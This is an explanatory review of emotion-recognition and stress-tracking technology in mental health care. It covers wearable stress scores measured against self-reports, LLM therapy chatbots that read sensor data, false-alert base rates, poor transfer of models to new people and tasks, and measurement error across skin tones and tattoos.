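# Emotion-Recognition AI in Mental Health Care: Measurement Error, User Burden and Other Harms

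## How emotion-tracking systems work in therapy and stress management

Emotion-recognition software infers a person's emotional state from signals such as heart rate, voice, facial movement, text or phone use. The most familiar consumer example is the stress score on a smartwatch or ring. Therapy programmes use related tools to track a patient's mood between sessions, and some newer chatbots use sleep and pulse data along with what the user types. These tools appeal because therapists are scarce and cost money, and because people are bad at remembering how they felt a few days earlier.

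These products use passive sensing and self-reports. Passive sensing collects data from a device without asking the user anything. A self-report is the person's own statement or rating of what they feel. When a phone repeatedly asks for short self-reports during daily life, researchers call this ecological momentary assessment (EMA). The two sources often disagree, and much of the debate about emotion recognition is about how to interpret these disagreements.

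### From the sensor to the suggestion

Emotion-tracking systems first collect signals from sensors. A smartwatch shines light into the skin of the wrist and measures how much returns, which varies with each pulse of blood. This is called photoplethysmography (PPG). Other sensors measure electrodermal activity (EDA), the changes in the skin's electrical conductance caused by sweating. Microphones record the voice, cameras record the face, and phones log when their owners move, call or scroll.

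Software then reduces the signal to features, which are numbers that summarise a stretch of it. One example is a measure of heart rate variability (HRV), the variation in the time between heartbeats. If four successive gaps between beats last 800, 850, 810 and 860 milliseconds, the differences between neighbours are 50, −40 and 50. The mean of their squares is 2,200, and the square root of that is about 47 milliseconds. This feature is called RMSSD. *Emotion-Aware Digital Twin for a Large Language Model-Based Personalized Therapy Solution* (Al Ghoul, 2026) describes it along with other HRV features. Heart rate tends to rise and HRV to fall under stress, so many commercial stress scores rely on HRV.

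A model estimates the person's state from the features. Some neural networks use the pulse trace directly instead of hand-made features. To train a model, developers need labels, which are self-reports or observers' judgements attached to the sensor data. Al Ghoul collected labels from 31 people who wore a wrist sensor and a chest belt during a baseline period, a stress test and time on a virtual-reality beach. Along the way, they rated their arousal (how activated they felt), valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling was) and relaxation.

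One of Al Ghoul's networks used 60-second stretches of pulse data from 28 of these people to estimate the probabilities of low and high arousal. It was right about 70% of the time on people whose data it had not been trained on, and it did about as well for valence and relaxation. It did worse on low arousal than on high. Al Ghoul used validation accuracy both to decide when to stop training and as the reported result, so the 70% figure may slightly overstate the network's accuracy.

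Designers then have to reduce hours of sensor data to a number, a colour or a word that the user sees. *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used the Oura ring, whose daily stress figure counts the minutes that the ring's software classifies as high stress or high recovery. "Stress" here is a label someone chose for a pattern in the pulse. Whether the label fits is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is named for.

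In the last step, an app may send a notification, suggest an exercise or alert a clinician when a score crosses a threshold. A just-in-time intervention is support delivered when the software's output indicates that the user needs it.

### One day with a stress tracker

An imaginary secondary school teacher illustrates how the parts of an emotion-tracking system work together. She wears a smartwatch, fills in a mood questionnaire for her therapist, and talks in the evening to a chatbot that can access the watch data.

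A smartwatch may show its wearer a poor recovery score in the morning because she slept badly or because the strap was loose, and the score looks the same in both cases. If she felt all right before she saw the score and feels tired afterward, the score may have caused some of the tiredness.

In the middle of a lesson, a user's phone might show a prompt asking her to rate her stress from one to seven. She might tap four just to dismiss it, which puts a careless label in her record. Researchers use the term annotation burden for the time and attention that labelling takes from a user, and the interruption and distress it causes. On a quieter day, she might have thought about the question and chosen "worried". Putting a feeling into words, or choosing a word for it, is called affect labelling, and it may itself change the feeling. Measurement reactivity is the broader term for any change in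 a feeling, a behaviour or a way of answering that results from measuring it.

Suppose a woman wearing a stress-tracking watch runs up two flights of stairs, laughing with a colleague. The watch sends a stress alert and suggests a two-minute breathing exercise. It has measured her raised pulse correctly but misclassified it as stress. She does the exercise and feels calmer, as most people would after sitting down for two minutes, so the alert seems to her to have worked. Unneeded alerts may be common. Shimgekar and colleagues cite a duoethnography (a study in which researchers examine their own experience together) that found only a fraction of the stress events a wearable flagged warranted any intervention.

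In the evening, the chatbot starts by asking about her stressful afternoon. The stairs are no longer in the record by then, because each stage received only the output of the stage before. A therapist who got a weekly summary would see "elevated stress, Tuesday" and have even less to check it against.

### Four kinds of system

Products string these links together differently, and the same mistake costs different things depending on where the chain ends.

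A consumer stress tracker stops at displaying a score. The company chooses the formula, and the wearer interprets the score, usually without a clinician's help or a questionnaire to compare it with.

Clinical mood monitoring relies much more on self-report. *Patient Acceptance of Self-Monitoring on Smartwatch in a Routine Digital Therapy*, by Nadal, Earley and colleagues, calls self-monitoring of mood and lifestyle habits the cornerstone of many therapies and studies patients who did it on a watch. Some researchers add passive sensing and fit a separate model to each patient. *Treating the Person, Not the Population* (Springer Nature Research Communities, 2026) describes how a team uses wearables and single-person models to map what triggers an individual's low moods, then writes a lifestyle plan based on the results. A wrong inference here can affect weeks of treatment, though a professional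 can, at least in principle, ask the patient about it.

Just-in-time interventions respond as soon as the system infers a person's emotional state. Their designers must decide when to offer support, what to offer and how much. A false alarm interrupts someone who was fine. Al Ghoul lists two apps, EliteHRV and CuesHub, that send stress alerts based on heart data from wearables.

Chatbots that read wearable data are the newest kind of emotion-tracking system. An ordinary chatbot depends on users to report their own state. *Integrating Physiological Data with Large Language Models for Empathic Human-AI Interaction* (2024) proposes using sensors to give the chatbot this information passively. An early example was BioBase, which combined sleep, heart-rate and activity tracking with techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a treatment that works on habits of thought and action. The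 chatbot in MEM-STRESS, which 30 people used during a four-week field study, receives plain-language statements of how yesterday's ring data differed from the user's own average. Its instructions give priority to the user's account when that differs from the data, which is sensible but only helps users who notice the difference and mention it.

### UbiMyTherapist

UbiMyTherapist (short for "You Be My Therapist"), a system from the University of Ottawa, attempts the whole process. It maintains what its lead developer, Al Ghoul, calls a digital twin, a continuously updated digital representation of the user. Three databases support the twin. They hold psychology texts, the user's personal and medical history, and a time-stamped record of the emotional states the software has estimated.

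Suppose a user writes that a friend has died and that they are not feeling good. A coordinating program fetches passages on grief from a CBT textbook and summaries of the user's diagnoses, medication and past week's emotion estimates. It sends these and the message to the language model GPT-4o, which writes the reply. The design also has a proactive mode, in which the system would respond to signs of distress unprompted, for example by talking a driver through a breathing exercise.

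Coverage of the project described abilities that the prototype people tried did not have. That prototype exchanged only text with users and replied only when someone wrote to it. Popa (2026), in *Researchers built an AI therapist that reads your smartwatch and earbuds*, writes that the system detects distress before the user asks for help. The University of Ottawa's *uOttawa researchers build mental health assistant powered by AI* describes it similarly near the top but, near the end, lists live interventions triggered by the smartwatch among the team's plans.

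Al Ghoul tested the system with simulated emotion records, again without live sensor data. The 24 volunteers each played one of three fictional people: a student before exams, someone grieving for a friend, or a person with borderline personality disorder. Each character had 30 days of records made to fit the story. Volunteers rated the full system at 4.50 out of 5 for therapist-like conversation. A version with the textbook but no personal data scored 3.92, and plain GPT-4o scored 1.25.

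That preference is real, but we can learn little about emotion recognition from it. The score rose from 3.92 to 4.50 when the medical history and the emotion records were added at the same time, so nobody can tell how much the emotion records contributed. Because the records were designed to match the characters, the test also could not show how the chatbot responds to an incorrect record. Al Ghoul's comment on the university's page that the results "confirmed that integrating real-time emotional context makes a real difference" overstates what the experiment showed.

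Five mental health professionals also rated transcripts and narrowly preferred the full system to GPT-4o with a good therapy prompt (4.02 against 3.82). They disagreed about the value of wearable data. Some thought it could reveal triggers between sessions. Others expected certain clients to find constant sensing dehumanising, and one pointed out that noisy readings could distract from what the client came to discuss.

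### Why a body signal leaves the feeling open

A pulse of 110 can come from fear, delight or climbing stairs, so even a perfect sensor could not identify the emotion from pulse alone. Most of these systems classify emotions by arousal and valence (how pleasant or unpleasant they feel). Heart rate and EDA follow arousal, which is high in both excitement and anxiety. The two emotions differ in valence, the difference a stressed person would care about.

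Emotions are accompanied by some patterns in the body. *The psychophysiology of guilt in healthy adults* summarises research on the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heart, sweat glands and other organs without conscious control. Its sympathetic branch, which readies the body for action, is prominent in fear, anxiety and anger. The parasympathetic branch, which conserves energy, predominates in relief and contentment, but also in sadness. The patterns therefore group feelings partly by what the body is preparing to do, and relief falls in the same group as sadness.

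Developers often recommend physiological signals because people can't mask them as easily as facial expressions. Al Ghoul makes this argument and calls the signals more objective. But signals that are hard to fake can still be hard to interpret. Shimgekar and colleagues, who build on such signals themselves, note that physiological and emotional stress responses correspond only weakly. Extra sensors resolve some of the ambiguity. For example, a motion sensor can rule out climbing stairs as the cause of a physiological change, but it can't show whether someone is giving a wedding speech or interviewing for a job.

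### The dispute between Ekman and Barrett

How much emotion tracking could improve depends partly on what an emotion is, which psychologists have debated for decades. In the 1960s Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen began to test Darwin's idea that certain facial expressions are common to all humans. Ekman later proposed six basic emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. *The Confrustion Constellation* lists some of their distinguishing features in the theory, including a characteristic speed of onset and a coherence of responses. Each emotion is a family of related states, so frustration can count as a form of anger. The cross-cultural evidence was substantial. *Social perception inferences of computer-generated faces* cites a study in which people across 27 countries largely agreed on which expression matched each of the six emotions.

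Coherence appeals to people who build sensors because, if anger has its own pattern in the body, software can look for that pattern. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* calls the idea that emotions have such patterns the fingerprints hypothesis.

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett rejects this view. According to her theory of constructed emotion, the brain makes an emotion by interpreting bodily sensations using the situation and concepts the person has learned. *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding* gives the example of someone whose brain anticipates a bear and the bad feelings an attack would bring, and categorises the experience as fear. The brain might interpret a racing heart as fear in that situation, but as excitement at the start of a race.

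*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by Barrett and four co-authors, examined whether people who feel an emotion reliably make the expected face, and whether they make that face only when they feel it. The review found that people scowl in anger more often than chance would predict, but that they often express anger in other ways and often scowl for other reasons. It concluded that nobody can confidently infer a feeling from a facial movement alone.

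Other studies fit that conclusion. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, researchers coded photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, only fear, happiness and surprise had facial expressions that were even moderately reliable and specific. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports two studies in northern Tanzania that found little evidence of universal emotion perception.

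Defenders of basic emotion theory accept that facial expressions vary. They argue that each emotion has a prototype face, and that people depart from it because of display rules (social norms about what to show), deliberate suppression or culture. Some add that laboratory experiments rarely make people properly angry or afraid. Newer versions of the theory, such as that of Dacher Keltner and colleagues, still treat the prototypes as signals of particular emotions but also allow context to affect how people perceive a face, according to *Interactions between faces and visual context in emotion perception*.

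Some researchers take positions outside the two camps. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) draws on appraisal theory, which holds that separate elements of an expression come from separate evaluations of an event, such as whether it is new or unwelcome. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (van Heijst, Ploeger and Kret, 2025) argues that basic-emotion and constructionist researchers study different features of emotion and could complement each other.

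Companies can sell a stress score without settling this debate, but the outcome affects how much to expect from better hardware. If emotions do have fingerprints beneath the noise, larger datasets and cleaner signals should eventually reveal them. If Barrett is right, the missing information lies in the situation and in the person's own interpretation of it, which a wrist sensor alone will never capture. For faces, the evidence favours Barrett on the practical question. People depart from the prototypical expressions so often that software can make only limited use of them, even if such prototypes exist.

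### Self-report as the reference, and whose emotion the label records

Researchers check a stress score against what the person reports, though they know self-report is flawed. A questionnaire about the past month misses the ups and downs within it. EMA relies less on memory but still depends on what people notice and are willing to report. Al Ghoul also points out that a rating may not line up with the moment the body changed, which gives a model noisy examples to learn from.

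Some researchers want to replace self-report for these reasons. Wang, Farb and Saab, in *Scalable Precision Psychiatry With an Objective Measure of Psychological Stress*, argue that progress in psychiatry requires an objective, unbiased assessment of mental well-being. Two of the three work for Mobio Interactive, a company with a research division in this area. But a new measure has to be checked against something. Stress hormones or heart rate can confirm that the body is under strain, but no instrument gives better access to the feeling itself than the person's own report, so self-report remains the reference by default. A mismatch between a watch's reading and the wearer's report is therefore ambiguous. The watch may be wrong, the wearer may have answered carelessly, or the reading and the report may measure different things.

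Much emotion recognition from faces and voices does not use the person's own report. Latif, Ali and colleagues (2022) point out in *AI-Based Emotion Recognition* that most existing datasets take their labels from human annotators, who record the emotion they perceive in a photograph or clip. Often the people in the recordings are actors. A model trained on such labels learns to predict perceived emotion (what an observer would say) rather than felt emotion (what the person would report), and its accuracy score measures agreement with observers. Wearable datasets more often use self-reports, presumably because observers can't identify an emotion from a pulse trace, though some label recordings by experimental condition. WESAD, a widely used dataset from 15 people, has "stress" and "amusement" conditions, and participants in the amusement condition watched eleven funny clips, so a recording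 can be labeled "amusement" even if the participant wasn't amused.

In therapy, the gap between what patients feel and what others perceive is widest in the cases that matter most. Many annotators would label a depressed patient who smiles politely through a video session "happy", and a model that gave the same label would be scored as accurate.

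## Comparisons of device readings with what people report feeling

Several groups have compared the stress score on Garmin watches, which runs from 0 to 100, with how stressed wearers said they felt at the same moment. In a Dutch study of several hundred students, the two were almost unrelated.

### Three months of watches and questionnaires

*Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji et al., 2025) used data from WARN-D, a project to build a warning system for depression in students. Participants wore a Garmin Vivosmart 4 for 85 days and received four short questionnaires a day on their phones. They rated one item, "I feel stressed right now", from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). The watch produced a stress score every three minutes from heart rate, HRV and movement. Garmin treats scores up to 25 as rest and divides higher ones into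 low, medium and high stress. Of the 1,193 students in the sample, 730 had enough data for the stress analysis.

The researchers averaged the watch's scores over the 30 minutes around each questionnaire. In simplified form, their model was:

watch score = student's usual level + b × (reported stress now − student's average reported stress) + effect of time of day + error

The within-person slope, b, is how much the score rises when a student feels one point more stressed than usual. Comparing people with themselves matters because some people have faster heart rates than others or give high ratings more readily.

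The average slope was 0.49 points on the 100-point score for each point on the 1-to-7 scale (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.63). A student who went from 1 to 7 would therefore gain about 3 points (6 × 0.49). The model's typical error was about 22 points, so nobody could detect a 3-point change by looking at the watch.

When reported stress rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how far values usually stray from their average), the score rose by 0.026 standard deviations. For wearers, who see the score and have to infer their stress from it, a jump of 22 points on the watch would go with a rise of roughly 0.03 points on the seven-point scale. The relationship is too small to be useful, though it is probably real, because 730 people with hundreds of prompts each are enough to detect very small effects.

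A measure can work for some people even if it works poorly on average. The students' individual slopes had a standard deviation of 1.29. If the slopes follow a bell curve, as the model assumes, about 35% of students had slopes below zero, meaning that their scores tended to fall when they felt more stressed. About 2–3% had slopes above 3, so their scores would rise by more than 18 points as their stress ratings went from 1 to 7. The score may be informative for those few students, but they would need weeks of self-reports to find out.

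The researchers also checked whether they had used the wrong time window, since stress might show in the body before a person reports it, or build up over hours. They tried five window lengths, from 15 minutes to 4 hours, each placed before, around or after the questionnaire. Across these 15 versions, the slope ranged from 0.17 to 0.67. Even with the best window, the score changed by only 4 points across the full scale. Using the highest score in each window instead of the average helped slightly.

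Time of day affected the watch's score much more than reported stress did. At the same level of reported stress, evening scores were about 23 points higher than morning scores. When the researchers left time of day out of the model, reported stress explained about 0.1% of the variation in scores.

### Tiredness and sleep did better

Two other measures from the same students and watches gave stronger results. Garmin's "body battery" estimates the wearer's remaining energy from 0 to 100. It fell by 1.55 points for each extra point of reported tiredness, or about 9 points across the full tiredness scale. The standardised effect was −0.082, three times the size of the effect for stress but still weak.

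Device readings matched self-reports most closely for sleep. Each extra point on "Last night, I slept well" was associated with about 20 more minutes of recorded sleep, even though sleeping well is not the same as sleeping long. The standardised effect was 0.26, ten times the effect for stress. Motion and pulse sensors can both help detect when sleep starts and ends, but a stressful hour at a desk has no start or end that they can help detect.

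Careless answers can't fully explain why the watch tracked stress so much less closely than sleep, since the same students answered both questions on the same phones. Low variation in the stress ratings doesn't explain the tenfold gap either. Students rated their stress low on average (2.43 out of 7), which leaves less variation for a watch to track, but their stress ratings varied from day to day about as much as their sleep ratings. However, a single question is a crude measure of stress, and students may have meant different things by the word.

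About 57% of all Garmin stress readings fell between 0 and 25, and their distribution has a break at exactly 25, the highest value that still counts as rest. Siepe and colleagues speculate that Garmin may want to avoid telling people too often that they are stressed. Nobody outside the company can check this, because the published description of the algorithm isn't detailed enough to reproduce it.

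WARN-D provides little direct evidence about therapy patients because it excluded students with moderate to high levels of depression, mania, thought disorders or substance-use problems, students in treatment for these problems, and those with moderate to severe suicidal thoughts. Among the students who remained, the severity of depressive symptoms made no detectable difference to how well the watch and the reports agreed. In patients, agreement could be stronger or weaker. Their stress may vary over a wider range, which would make a relationship easier to find, but Siepe and colleagues cite work in which people with more depressive symptoms showed larger gaps between self-reports and sensor data.

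### Does the score follow excitement instead?

Heart rate tracks how aroused people are, not whether the feeling is pleasant, so the stress score might reflect pleasant excitement that people wouldn't report as feeling "stressed". Denise van der Mee, a neuroscientist at VU Amsterdam, and her colleagues examined this in *Are you stressed or just excited?*. For 28 days, 95 healthy Dutch university students (80 women) wore a Garmin watch and reported their mood five times a day.

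The Stress Score rose with positive moods of moderate and high intensity but had no detectable relationship with negative moods, including those of high arousal. It fell as students felt calmer or more relaxed, and there was a trend towards higher scores when they felt more enthusiastic. The researchers concluded that the score's name is "incorrect and misleading to consumers".

The researchers attribute this pattern to the score's reliance on the parasympathetic branch of the nervous system, which is more active at rest. A high score therefore means that the wearer is not relaxed, which accounts for the results on calm and enthusiasm. It is less clear why anxiety or anger wouldn't also raise the score. Healthy students may seldom have felt strongly negative during those four weeks, leaving too few bad moments to analyse. So I would put more weight on the finding that pleasant excitement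 raises the score than on the claim that distress doesn't affect it.

### Why the score can work in a laboratory

Rosenbach, Itzkovitch and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements*, tested the same watch model indoors. They ran a pilot with 29 people, then a main study with 60 that they preregistered, fixing their plan before collecting the data. Participants alternated between rest and mentally stressful tasks while wearing the Garmin on the wrist and, on the chest, a Polar H10 strap, which records the heart's electrical signal.

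In the laboratory, Garmin's stress score differed clearly between tasks and rest, and it agreed with heart rate and HRV from the chest strap. But the score only marginally predicted how stressed people said they felt, and heart rate alone predicted this better. The laboratory and Dutch field findings on felt stress therefore differ much less than they first seem to.

Telling tasks from rest in an experiment is also easier than detecting stress in daily life with a watch. The researcher chooses a stressor strong enough to affect most people, knows to the second when it starts, and keeps participants seated. *Machine Learning Frameworks for Wearable-Based Stress Modeling in Naturalistic Settings* (Sharma, Janakiraman and Chen, 2026) reviews 34 studies of stress detection in everyday life and explains that nobody there knows in advance when stress will begin, how long it will last or what will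 cause it, and that the wearer's movements corrupt the signal. The wearer also has to supply the stress labels, since no experimenter is there to do it.

A model can do well in the laboratory by recognising which task a person is doing, without measuring how they feel. Touati and Fekete (2026), in *Crouching Task, Hidden State*, trained a classifier on recordings from a standard stress test with seven conditions, including rest, waiting and three levels of mental arithmetic. The recordings covered brain activity, heart, skin, face, posture and eye movements. A version that used only eye movements identified the conditions about as accurately as the full version. People look at different parts of a screen during different tasks, so a model can identify the task from their gaze.

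Touati and Fekete then tested whether a model that recognised the conditions better also matched people's behaviour better. A model with eye tracking identified the conditions much more accurately than one without it, but within a condition it generally matched people's errors, missed answers and reaction times no better. The researchers tuned the two models separately, so eye tracking may not account for the whole difference in accuracy. Behaviour is also an imperfect measure of stress, because people answered faster but made more mistakes on the harder levels, which could count as doing better or worse.

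They also applied the classifier, unchanged, to a task in which people track moving objects. Its output rose with the average difficulty that people reported for each level of the task, but it did not rise when the same person found one round harder than another at the same level. A stress tracker has to detect such differences within a person, because no experimenter sets the difficulty for most of an ordinary day.

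### Bodily stress and felt stress

Defenders of the devices object to these comparisons because the scores were never presented as measures of what people feel. TechRadar's *I'm a smartwatch expert* points out that the devices log all arousal as "stress", whatever caused it. Its writer asked the AI coach in the app of WHOOP, another wearables maker, which kind of stress the app measures. The coach answered that the metric is physiological and does not show how the user feels emotionally.

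The distinction is sound, and Siepe and colleagues make a version of it themselves. They describe a "semantic gap" between what physiologists and ordinary speakers mean by stress, and cite a study in which Garmin stress scores rose after vaccination even in people who reported no side effects, presumably because their bodies were responding to the vaccine. Such a score could still help to predict illness or poor sleep because it contains information that people can't report.

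Whether the reply is an adequate defence of the products depends on what users are told. Garmin's *Stress Tracking* page explains that a new job or a first date can raise the score, and that the data don't show why a state occurs. Garmin also suspends the score during physical activity, which should prevent some false readings from climbing stairs. But the same page describes the change from blue to orange bars at level 25 as "the key to identifying stressed and relaxed states". Some watches also respond to an unusually high score with an alert and a guided breathing exercise, which makes sense for someone who is anxious but not for someone enjoying a first date.

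Google words this more carefully. In the card reproduced in *How Fitbit can help you measure stress*, it calls the detected events "body responses" and defines them as "moments of physical stress or excitement". But in the next sentence it invites users to reflect on their stress, which makes the meaning ambiguous again. WHOOP's explanation is the clearest of the three, but the TechRadar writer got it by asking.

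A stress score meant to protect physical health would need to distinguish pleasant from unpleasant arousal just as much as one meant to describe feelings. In VU Amsterdam's *Smartwatches' Stress Monitors Fail to Distinguish Between Excitement and Stress* (2023), van der Mee points out that brief excitement generally does the body no harm, while prolonged negative stress does. She wants a more neutral word than "stress", partly because many people take the reading as true and may start to worry.

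The comparison with the chest strap provides reasonable support for the construct validity of these scores as measures of bodily arousal at rest. There is very little support for their validity as measures of felt stress, which is what therapy apps and chatbots usually need to measure.

### How many alerts would be right

In its summary of the Dutch results, Leiden University (2025) said that wearers rarely reported feeling stressed when their watches indicated stress. Even a good detector would produce some of these mismatches, because most of the day isn't stressful.

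Suppose an app divides 15 waking hours into 60 periods of 15 minutes, and the user is stressed in 6 of them. The app flags 80% of the stressful periods (its sensitivity) and leaves 85% of the others unflagged (its specificity). These assumed figures are generous given the studies above.

The app flags 4.8 of the 6 stressful periods (0.80 × 6) and 8.1 of the 54 ordinary ones (0.15 × 54). The user gets about 13 alerts, of which about 5 (37%) are correct.

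| | 85% specificity | 95% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts per day | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| False alerts per day | 8.1 | 2.7 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 37% | 64% |
| Share of all periods classified correctly | 84.5% | 93.5% |

Raising specificity to 95% removes two-thirds of the false alerts, but more than a third of the remaining alerts are wrong. The figures in the second column hold only if the app still detects as much real stress, but developers often reduce false alerts by raising the threshold, which makes the app miss more of it.

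The bottom row shows why published accuracy figures can mislead. *Stress Detection from Multimodal Wearable Sensor Data* (2025) puts the accuracy of most laboratory studies between 85% and 95%, and both columns fall roughly in that range. An app that never sent an alert would be right in 54 of the 60 periods, or 90% of the time, which is higher than the accuracy in the first column.

Laboratory sessions often contain far more stress than a normal day. If 30 of the 60 periods were stressful, the app with 85% specificity would send 24 correct alerts and 4.5 false ones, so 84% of its alerts would be right. On a quiet day with only 2 stressful periods, about 16% of the same app's alerts would be right. People who are rarely stressed would therefore get the least reliable alerts.

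*Wearable Meets LLM for Stress Management* (Neupane, Dongre and colleagues, 2025), the duoethnography that Shimgekar and colleagues cite, follows two of its own researchers, both PhD students, who wore Samsung watches for 22 days. When the CuesHub app detected a possible stress event, it asked them what was happening and how it felt. They logged 98 events and rated 43 as negative, 30 as neutral and 25 as positive.

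The two students wanted help from a chatbot for only 22 of the 98. Of the 43 negative events, 23 needed no intervention, including hurrying to catch a flight and working on a paper. The student who used the chatbot soon after each alert sought help 16 times, while the one who mostly waited until evening did so 6 times, perhaps because some of the trouble had passed by then. Two people who designed their own chatbots can't establish a rate for anyone else, but their logs show that alerts can misidentify a feeling and that people may not want help even when an alert is correct.

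### New people, new tasks and new devices

The calculation above assumes that an app's sensitivity and specificity stay the same for a new customer. Researchers can test this with leave-one-subject-out validation, which trains a model on everyone except one person, tests it on that person, and repeats the process for each participant. An easier test mixes everyone's data, so the model is trained and tested on different minutes from the same people. *Cross-Modality Investigation on WESAD Stress Classification* (2025) treats the large gap between the two results on the WESAD dataset as its main finding. The easier test does not show how well a model will work for a new customer.

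*Why Nonlinear Models Matter* (2025) reports results from the stricter test, on people left out of training, for three datasets. Average accuracy was 0.71 for telling stress from exercise, 0.63 for data on exam performance and 0.50 for mental workload, all well below the results of ordinary testing. Accuracy also varied widely between people. Sharma and colleagues warn that when the same people are measured repeatedly, information about them can easily leak into a test by accident and inflate the result.

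An anxiety-detection model's performance can drop as much when the situation changes as when the person changes. Sahu, Gupta and Lone (2025), in *Are Anxiety Detection Models Generalizable?*, had 111 students in India give a speech, join a group discussion and do an interview while sensors recorded heart activity and electrodermal activity (EDA). The students rated their own anxiety after each activity. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen anxious case higher than a randomly chosen calm one. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1.

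The best model scored 0.82 when trained and tested on the same activity. When the researchers trained on one activity and tested on another, the score fell to between 0.59 and 0.62, even though the people were the same. Tests between this dataset and two public ones gave best averages of 0.62 and 0.67. The models had apparently learned more about how the body responds to giving a speech than about anxiety.

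*Extending Stress Detection Reproducibility to Consumer Wearable Sensors* (Amin, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 American students with a Garmin Forerunner 55s and several research devices. It used the watch's heart data rather than Garmin's own score. A model trained on other people and other devices in earlier studies separated mental arithmetic from rest with a median AUROC of 0.97. This is strong evidence that a cheap watch can supply usable data and that a model can work on people it was not trained on.

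The same model scored only 0.75 when the researchers added sudden loud noises and a hand in ice water to the arithmetic. It had been trained on arithmetic and rest, but not on the other two stressors. For a quarter of the students, it scored about 0.51 or lower, hardly better than guessing. The device also mattered. With an Empatica E4 wristband, a model that used both heart and skin data scored 0.95 on arithmetic when trained within the study and 0.72 when trained outside it.

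*FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) is a broader comparison, covering 16 types of model and 19 public datasets of pulse and EDA recordings. It reports F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's detections that are right with the share of real cases it finds. Models trained on stimulus labels, which mark a recording as stressful if the task was meant to cause stress, scored at best 0.63 on datasets labelled with the wearers' own reports, but reached 0.87 on datasets labelled by experts.

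Singh and colleagues' results for daily life are mixed. Models trained on some real-life datasets and tested on others reached an F1 score of at most 0.49, while models trained on semi-realistic tasks, such as online job interviews, reached up to 0.88 on real-life data. The researchers see promise in training on such tasks. But 0.88 is the best of several results, and F1 scores from different datasets aren't strictly comparable because they depend on how common each class is in the test data. Performance within individual real-life datasets varied just as much. For valence, the best model scored 0.94 on a five-day study of 88 people and 0.41 on a 13-week study of 44 people at a university.

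Observers' labels of emotion also differ from what people report feeling. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested models trained on observers' judgements against speakers' own reports, measuring agreement on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Agreement was about 0 for activation (arousal, or how strong a feeling is) and about 0.3 for valence (how pleasant it is). Agreement on valence rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when people talked about something that mattered to them personally. This is encouraging for therapy, where people often talk about such things, but it applies only to valence.

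Because of these problems, some designers no longer apply a single standard to everyone. Shimgekar and colleagues cite poor transfer between people as a reason for using each person's own average in MEM-STRESS. A personal baseline accounts for differences in resting heart rate, but it can't distinguish excitement from distress. The slope of 0.49 in the Dutch study already comes from comparing each student with their own average.

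## Audits of error across groups of users

An accuracy figure averages over everyone in a test, so it can hide the fact that a system works well for one group and badly for another. Suppose an app classifies 200 moments from each of two groups of users, and the users are distressed in 40 of each group's moments. The numbers below are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Distress, flagged | 32 | 20 |
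| Distress, missed | 8 | 20 |
| No distress, flagged | 24 | 12 |
| No distress, not flagged | 136 | 148 |
| Overall accuracy | 84% | 84% |
| Share of distress missed | 20% | 50% |

The app misses a fifth of the cases of distress in group A and half of those in group B. It also raises fewer false alarms in group B, so it is right 168 times out of 200 in both groups, and a company could truthfully advertise it as equally accurate for everyone.

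Gaps in error between groups can start in the sensor, if it measures some bodies less accurately than others, in the labels, if the people who rated the emotions misread some groups, or in the model, if its training data included few people from the affected group. Knowing the source helps in choosing a fix, because a better sensor won't correct biased labels.

### Skin tone, sweat and heart signals

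Melanin, the pigment that darkens skin, absorbs some of the light that a watch shines into the wrist, so less of the pulse signal returns. *Photoplethysmography in Diverse Skin Tones*, a 2025 review, attributes weaker signals and more misreadings on darker skin to this absorption.

The effect of skin tone on measured heart rate is less clear. Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality*, note conflicting results among earlier studies, none of which measured melanin. *Investigating the accuracy of Garmin PPG sensors on differing skin types* found little average error compared with an electrocardiogram. Individual readings could be far off, but the error generally didn't vary with skin tone.

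Stress scores also use heart rate variability (HRV), which depends on the exact timing of each beat and is easier to distort than average heart rate. Suppose a wearer's true RMSSD, a common measure of HRV, is 30 milliseconds, and the watch misplaces each beat by a random error with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. Each difference between neighbouring gaps involves three beats, and the middle one counts twice, so the errors add (1² + 2² + 1²) × 10² = 600 to the mean square. Unless the software filters out the noise, the watch reports √(900 + 600), or about 39 milliseconds. The average heart rate hardly changes, but the higher RMSSD makes the wearer look more relaxed than she is.

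*Photoplethysmography in Diverse Skin Tones* describes heart-rate variability (HRV) as little studied in relation to skin pigmentation. Many of the heart-rate tests also use exercise bikes. Hung, Serwa and colleagues (2025) compared a Fitbit with a chest strap during cycling in *Validity of heart rate measurements in wrist-based monitors across skin tones*, and Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues (2026) tested four brands during cycling in *PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy in Hispanic Adults with Fitzpatrick III–V Skin Tones*. Stress trackers need to be tested on how well they measure HRV in people of all skin tones who are sitting still.

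Tattoos may be a bigger problem than skin tone. In *The Effect of Tattoos on Heart Rate Validity*, Navalta, Perez and colleagues (2025) had 25 people wear an optical armband over tattooed skin. The armband's heart rate readings were off by an average of 22.9% at rest, when a stress score is most useful, and 5.1% during running.

An accurate sensor can also give misleading results, because resting heart rate variability (HRV) differs between groups. *The physiological cost of coping*, a meta-analysis of discrimination and HRV, lists two American studies, of 350 and 1,037 people, in which Black participants' resting HRV was about half a standard deviation higher than white participants'. An HRV-based stress score with one cut-off for everyone would tend to rate those Black participants as calmer.

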